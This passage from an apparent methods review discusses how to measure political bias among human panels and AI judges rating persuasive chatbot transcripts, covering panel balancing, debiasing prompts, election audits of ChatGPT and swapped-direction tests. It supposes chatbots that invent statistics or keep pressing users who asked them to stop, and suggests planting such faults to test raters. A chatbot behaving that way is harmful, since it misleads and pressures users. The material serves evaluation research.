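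Members of a politically mixed panel may listen mainly to their political allies, which could split the panel into two separate conversations. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) found that people turned to others who shared their politics for help with tasks unrelated to politics, even when someone else was more accurate.

Even a polite discussion without a dominant member can change the verdict. If both camps move halfway towards the balanced average, their ratings go from 5.6 and 4.2 to 5.25 and 4.55 for left-directed transcripts, and from 4.4 and 5.0 to 4.55 and 4.85 for right-directed ones. The balanced averages stay the same, but both kinds of transcript now pass the rule that each camp must approve. If the assessors moved only to be agreeable, they have hidden their disagreement without learning anything about the chatbots.

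Assessors should rate alone first. Researchers can then show them each other's reasons, without names, parties or scores, and ask for a second rating. If ratings change after someone points out a false statistic, the discussion has probably helped. Researchers should still use the first ratings to measure bias, because assessors made them independently.

### Choosing what to balance

For a conversation about gun laws, researchers should balance the panel by position on gun laws, because balancing by party can leave it lopsided. Suppose a panel has 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, and 90% of the Democrats but only 40% of the Republicans support the law the chatbots discuss. The panel then has 65 supporters and 35 opponents. With the averages from the example, left-directed transcripts would score 0.5 points higher than right-directed ones, instead of 0.2.

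Party still matters if the chatbot mentions politicians or the assessors know who sponsored it. Strength of feeling matters too, because people with firmer views tend to be more biased. Fifty passionate supporters and fifty lukewarm opponents are balanced in number, but their biases probably won't cancel.

A panel balanced between left and right can also miss other disagreements. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the Community Notes model to 212.9 million ratings and found that adding a second scale improved its predictions. They interpret this scale as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news organisations. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those near the middle of the second scale, but only 11.7% of those furthest from the middle. The unpublished notes may have been less helpful for other reasons, and adding the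 second scale wouldn't by itself make X publish them.

How much this matters depends on the topic. Ratings of notes about guns, elections and immigration divided almost entirely along the first scale, so balancing the panel on that scale alone may be enough for the gun chatbot. Notes about Ukraine and Gaza divided people about as much along the second scale as along the first. COVID notes were also among the furthest from the middle of the second scale, so a panel judging a chatbot on vaccines should include people on the left and right who trust health authorities, and people on both sides who don't.

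Moderates shouldn't replace strong supporters and opponents on the panel. They may be less biased, but they may also have less reason to look for flaws. *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2019) found that politically diverse teams of Wikipedia editors produced better articles than teams of moderates or teams that all leaned the same way. Wikipedia editors work together and can correct each other, so the result may not apply to people rating transcripts alone. A safer design keeps both camps and reports moderates' ratings separately, because pooling all the ratings could make a serious dispute look milder if the panel happened to include many moderates.

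In a country with many parties, a panel doesn't necessarily need a seat for each one. If two chatbots argue for and against a specific law, the panel needs equal numbers of supporters and opponents, whichever parties they vote for. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the single scale in Community Notes followed the main political divide in all 13 countries they studied, but in Japan and Brazil it also reflected attitudes towards elites.

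Some issues have more than two sides, and requiring every camp to approve then becomes very strict. If each camp has an independent 80% chance of approving a transcript, two camps will both approve it 64% of the time, but five will all approve it only 33% of the time.

A balanced panel is hard to recruit when very few people hold one of the positions. If only 5% of people oppose a policy, a researcher must screen about 1,000 people to find 50 opponents. Weighting each side to count for half is a poor substitute, because a weighted panel of 95 supporters and 5 opponents is only about as precise as a balanced panel of 19. Community Notes has a related problem in small language communities. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.9% of notes overall, but the difference disappeared after they adjusted for the smaller number of ratings.

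Giving such a small group half the say is also debatable. Allen and colleagues warn that an ordinary average could let a majority endorse falsehoods about a marginalised group. But a strict veto could let the few people who believe a discredited medical theory block every accurate chatbot that argues against it. Equal weight for a minority is easier to justify for complaints about threats or pressure, since people with unpopular views can tell when a chatbot keeps arguing after a user has asked it to stop. The chatbot's factual claims are better left to fact-checkers.

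### Mistakes that both camps make

A politically balanced panel can cancel opposing biases, but it can't correct a mistake that both camps make. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* explains that the usual statistical case for averaging a crowd's estimates assumes that people's errors are uncorrelated and that people are right on average.

Suppose each gun chatbot invents a convincing statistic and nobody on the panel checks it. If the assessors had known it was invented, they would all have lowered their ratings by 1.5 points, so the balanced averages should be 3.4 and 3.2 instead of 4.9 and 4.7. Both kinds of transcript would fail. Swapping the direction doesn't reveal the mistake either, because the congruence gap is 1.0 whether the ratings are all correct or all 1.5 points too high.

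Requiring both camps to approve does not protect against a false statistic that both believe. Shared mistakes can also make a panel too harsh. For example, supporters and opponents of gun control might both dislike AI and treat ordinary politeness from a chatbot as flattery.

Researchers can look for mistakes like these by planting faults in some transcripts. If neither camp lowers its rating when a chatbot invents a statistic, the panel can't detect that kind of dishonesty, however well balanced it is.

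## Do instructions, training or AI judges reduce the bias?

The most promising instruction for assessors is to imagine the other side using the same methods, although psychologists have tested it on ratings of evidence, not of fairness. Telling people to be fair does little to reduce the bias. AI judges can read thousands of transcripts cheaply, but they may also favour one side, and combining several judges doesn't necessarily remove that bias.

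### Imagining the opposite result

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, returned to the death-penalty experiment to test whether instructions could remove the bias. They compared two sets of instructions, which Stafford (2017) describes in *How to overcome bias*. One told participants to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror. The other asked them at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had "produced results on the other side of the issue".

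Participants told to be objective were as biased as those in the original experiment. Those told to imagine the opposite result no longer rated studies that supported their views as better, and their views didn't become more extreme. One plausible reason is that people who favour their own side already think they are being fair, so being told to be objective gives them no reason to change.

The experiment doesn't establish Stafford's conclusion that people want the truth and only lack a method for finding it. Telling people to be fair may not make them want to be fair, so the instruction's failure to reduce bias doesn't rule out a motive for the bias. Thaler's experiment on trust in news found such a motive.

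Lord and colleagues tested 150 people across two experiments, one on the death penalty and the other on impressions of personality. No one seems to have directly replicated the death-penalty experiment. The original experiment found a much larger bias than later ones did, so the remedy may also remove less of the bias in a bigger sample.

For the gun-control transcript, a researcher could ask the assessor, "Would you have given the same rating if the chatbot had used these methods to argue for looser laws?" The assessor would then run a swapped-direction test in her head, but she might imagine the second chatbot behaving worse than the first.

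The instruction could also shrink the congruence gap without improving people's judgments. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* offers two explanations of why considering the opposite moderates judgments. People may split the difference between two views, or they may become less certain and choose a middle answer. An opponent of gun control who would have given a threatening chatbot a 2 might then give it a 4, which would reduce the gap but make her rating less accurate.

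### Accuracy prompts, rubrics and training

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises several experiments on people before repeating them with AI models. In one, asking people to justify their opinions of a 2007 energy law didn't change those opinions. In another, prompts to be accurate helped people resist politicised claims about fracking and carbon nanotubes, as did warnings and corrections.

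In a third experiment, people rated arguments about oil drilling and immigration along party lines only when the researchers presented the parties as sharply divided. This suggests a simple precaution for researchers who recruit assessors, which is to avoid introducing a transcript as part of a partisan fight.

The table includes two results from earlier sections, because they come closer to judgments of fairness.

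| What researchers did | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Told them to be objective | Studies of the death penalty | Bias remained |
| Asked them to imagine the opposite result | Studies of the death penalty | Bias disappeared |
| Asked them to justify their opinions | An energy law | No change in opinion |
| Prompted them to be accurate | Fracking and carbon nanotubes | Politicised claims had less effect |
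| Asked about groups from opposing sides | How much unfairness matters | Double standard about half as large |
| Said that an independent group had questioned a claim | Whether an attack on John Kerry was fair | Party gap shrank, by more than half for some people |

Only the last row is about judging whether a particular attempt at persuasion was fair. In that case, information about the claim helped, rather than advice about how to think.

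Paying assessors for accuracy is difficult when nobody knows the correct fairness rating. Researchers could instead plant faults in the transcripts and pay assessors for finding them. A supporter of stricter laws would then have a reason to look for an invented statistic in her own side's transcript. But payment wouldn't help her decide whether the question about the daughter's school went too far.

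Brief rules about what to ignore haven't removed the bias. It persisted when Edwards and Smith told students to judge only whether a conclusion followed, and when Tannenbaum and colleagues told participants to put the example aside. A detailed rubric may do better if it replaces "Was the chatbot fair?" with questions such as "Did it continue after the user asked it to stop?" But if one of the questions is whether the chatbot "exaggerated" a danger, the assessor still has to decide how large the danger is.

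Choosing open-minded assessors seems no more useful than choosing intelligent ones. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* reviews studies in which people who scored higher on scales of open-minded thinking showed about as much myside bias as everyone else, although they were less prone to most other biases. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* found no reliable link between myside bias and any of 15 measures of individual differences. These findings are correlational, so training may still help, but they suggest teaching assessors a specific routine rather than trying to make them more open-minded in general.

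Two kinds of training have had some success on related tasks. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* gave people an invented study, told them it was invented, and then tried to stop them believing it. Teaching people about belief perseverance helped, as did giving them three arguments for the opposite conclusion. An assessor's problem is slightly different, because the transcript she is reading hasn't been retracted.

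The training in *Political polarization* is closer to her task. Partisans tend to overestimate what their opponents know, and so conclude that anyone who disagrees is ignoring the truth on purpose. Prompting them to think about how knowledge shapes opinion made them judge opponents less harshly. An assessor with this training might be slower to treat a false statistic as a lie. But if the advocacy group did invent the figure, she could be too generous.

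### Two AI judges in an election audit

Two audits of ChatGPT from November 2026 show how researchers can use AI judges without assuming they are neutral. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent election questions through each user's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off.

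Claude Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic and GPT-6.1 from OpenAI then scored every answer for slant, from −3 (pro-Democratic) to +3 (pro-Republican). The judges read a question's four answers side by side in shuffled order, and the researchers didn't tell them which ones used memory. An answer with memory and one without differed by 0.12 standard deviations (roughly 0.1 points on the scale) more than two answers with the same memory setting did. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party.

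If both judges rated every answer half a point too far towards the Democratic side, the error would cancel out when the researchers calculated the difference between ratings with and without memory. The researchers also found, without relying on the judges, that turning memory on for Democratic users reduced the share of answers that named the Republican candidate first from 56% to 48%.

After the election, Princeton CITP repeated the audit with 167 users and the same judges. The extra difference between answers with and without memory was 0.16 standard deviations. The movement towards the user's party was 0.08, which could more easily be due to chance (p = .07).

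On a set of repeated news questions, the average ratings were −0.93 and −0.92 in the two audits. The close match suggests that the judges used the scale consistently, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT favoured the Democratic side by nearly a point. If the judges would rate a balanced answer −0.5, ChatGPT's true lean is less than half the measured one.

The audits measured slant in answers to questions, not whether attempts to persuade were fair. Researchers could still use a similar design to compare two versions of a persuasive chatbot, as long as both argue for the same side.

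### Where a human and a model agree

An AI judge's ratings are easiest to trust when the task is close to counting. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, GPT-5.2 rated how strongly chatbots used ten persuasion strategies in 4,790 conversations, and a research assistant checked 100 of them. The table shows six of the strategies. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with partial credit for near misses.

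| Strategy | Correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Urging the user to take action | 0.914 | 0.940 |
| Citing sources, evidence and numbers | 0.881 | 0.900 |
| Rebutting the user | 0.512 | 0.720 |
| Appealing to morals and values | 0.559 | 0.583 |
| Treating the discussion as joint problem-solving | 0.286 | 0.486 |
| Hedging and admitting trade-offs | 0.114 | 0.215 |

Citations of named sources are easy to see in the text. Hedging is harder to identify, and the rubric added to the difficulty by combining admitting uncertainty with presenting real trade-offs. The assistant gave more weight to uncertain language, while GPT-5.2 focused on trade-offs. Asking about each separately might have improved agreement.

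The low figure for hedging doesn't show that GPT-5.2 was wrong, because it was compared with only one person and we don't know how well two people would have agreed. The high figures may be too high, because an assistant who could see the model's ratings might have been influenced by them. Judging fairness is more like recognising hedging than spotting a citation, so an AI judge that finds every source may still be poor at judging manipulation.

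Pate and colleagues found that AI ratings of argument strength often didn't follow people's. In one experiment, model and human ratings were at most moderately correlated in any condition. In another, the correlations were weak and could have been due to chance. The models included GPT-4o mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, which are older or smaller than today's leading models.

### Do AI judges favour their own side?

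AI judges may favour arguments that match their political lean, but the evidence is indirect. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites research in which models rated left-leaning news outlets as more credible and objective than right-leaning ones. Real differences between the outlets could explain some of the gap in ratings.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions in front of an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Debaters won more often when they defended the position they had favoured beforehand. They may have argued it better. But models with similar training plausibly share views, so the judge may have preferred the conclusion it already favoured.

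A second judge, GPT-5-chat, compared arguments that the same debater model had written for opposite sides. It rated the arguments against the debater's own position as better, especially for clarity and relevance. This is evidence against the idea that the debaters argued better for their own positions. The researchers measured the debaters' positions but not the judge's, so they could not test the judge for myside bias.

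A judge can also react to who is speaking. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) summarises a preregistered experiment in which AI systems rated identical arguments attributed to different organisations. On a scale from 0 to 1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol rated an argument about national security 0.639 when it was attributed to College Republicans and 0.359 when it was attributed to the anti-war group CODEPINK. For an argument about civil rights, the ratings were almost the same (0.721 and 0.742).

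CODEPINK's name had a much larger effect on GPT-6 Sol's rating of one of the two arguments, perhaps because an anti-war group seemed unlikely to make that argument. Adjusting a judge's ratings by a fixed amount can't correct this kind of error. Hiding the sponsor's name from the judge is safer, and researchers can do the same with people.

Loi thinks AI systems may sometimes consider the source, since a speaker's position can be useful evidence when nobody can check a claim. He objects that they do so without a consistent rule. In an earlier, exploratory audit, Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its rating of one argument because the named source seemed unlikely to make it, and raised its rating of another for much the same reason.

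### Do opposing AI judges balance each other?

Choosing judges with different politics doesn't guarantee a balanced average. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three models that had appeared left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning in the researchers' own tests. They agreed closely (kappa between 0.84 and 0.91). On a scale where positive scores mean left-leaning, they gave an average of 50.1 to a clearly left-wing text, −62.3 to a clearly right-wing text and 15.5 to a text meant to be balanced. Either that text wasn't quite balanced or all three judges put the centre in the wrong place, in which case averaging their scores wouldn't correct the error.

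Another option is to instruct one model to judge as a left-wing person and then as a right-wing person. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models playing a left-leaning person endorsed messages less when the messages contained persuasion techniques, while models playing a right-leaning person hardly changed their ratings. If both personas had to approve a transcript, the left-leaning one would mostly decide whether the techniques were acceptable. The difference may also reflect how models portray conservatives rather than how conservatives judge.

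Judges also disagree about how large a difference between two texts counts as bias. Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety therefore used Gemini 3.1 Pro to train their model on paired political topics and GPT-5.5 to evaluate it, because with a single judge the model might have scored well just by learning that judge's preferences. They report that different judges still ranked the models in the same order. A score of 38% for even treatment thus depends partly on the judge, but the finding that one model is more even-handed than another depends less on it.

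*Poli-Bias* (2026) tests how models treat countries in political conflicts. Its main judge was Claude, and the researchers tested no other Anthropic model. To check the judge's ratings, they had a second company's model rescore every pair of answers, hid the countries' names, and asked two people to rate 50 pairs without seeing the AI ratings. Hiding the names had only a minor effect on the scores, which is some evidence that the judge wasn't favouring particular countries.

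### Swapping the direction for an AI judge

An AI judge needs the same swapped-direction test as a person, because a model's claim to be neutral is no better evidence than a person's. The test is easier to run on a model in one respect, because the same model can rate both versions of a case in separate sessions, with no record of the other version in either.

An AI judge's scores are harder to interpret because a single judge has no opposing camp. Suppose it gives left-directed transcripts 5.2 and right-directed ones 4.6. The 0.6-point difference combines the judge's lean with any real difference in conduct. The balanced human panel in the earlier example gave 4.9 and 4.7, a difference of 0.2. The AI judge therefore favours the left by 0.4 points more than the panel does. If the paired transcripts really matched in conduct and the panel's 0.2 came from unequal bias between its two camps,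 the AI judge's full 0.6 would be bias.

Researchers should also report the result for each topic. A judge that favours the left by 0.8 points on guns and the right by 0.8 points on taxes would have an average lean of zero but be unfair on both topics.

Passing the test would show that changing the side made little difference to the judge's ratings on the tested topics, but not that the ratings were right. A judge that gives every transcript a 5 would pass. To catch such a judge, researchers can plant lies and threats in the transcripts, as with a human panel, and check that the judge marks them down, and does so equally on both sides. They should also repeat the test whenever they change the model or the rubric, because either change could bring the bias back.
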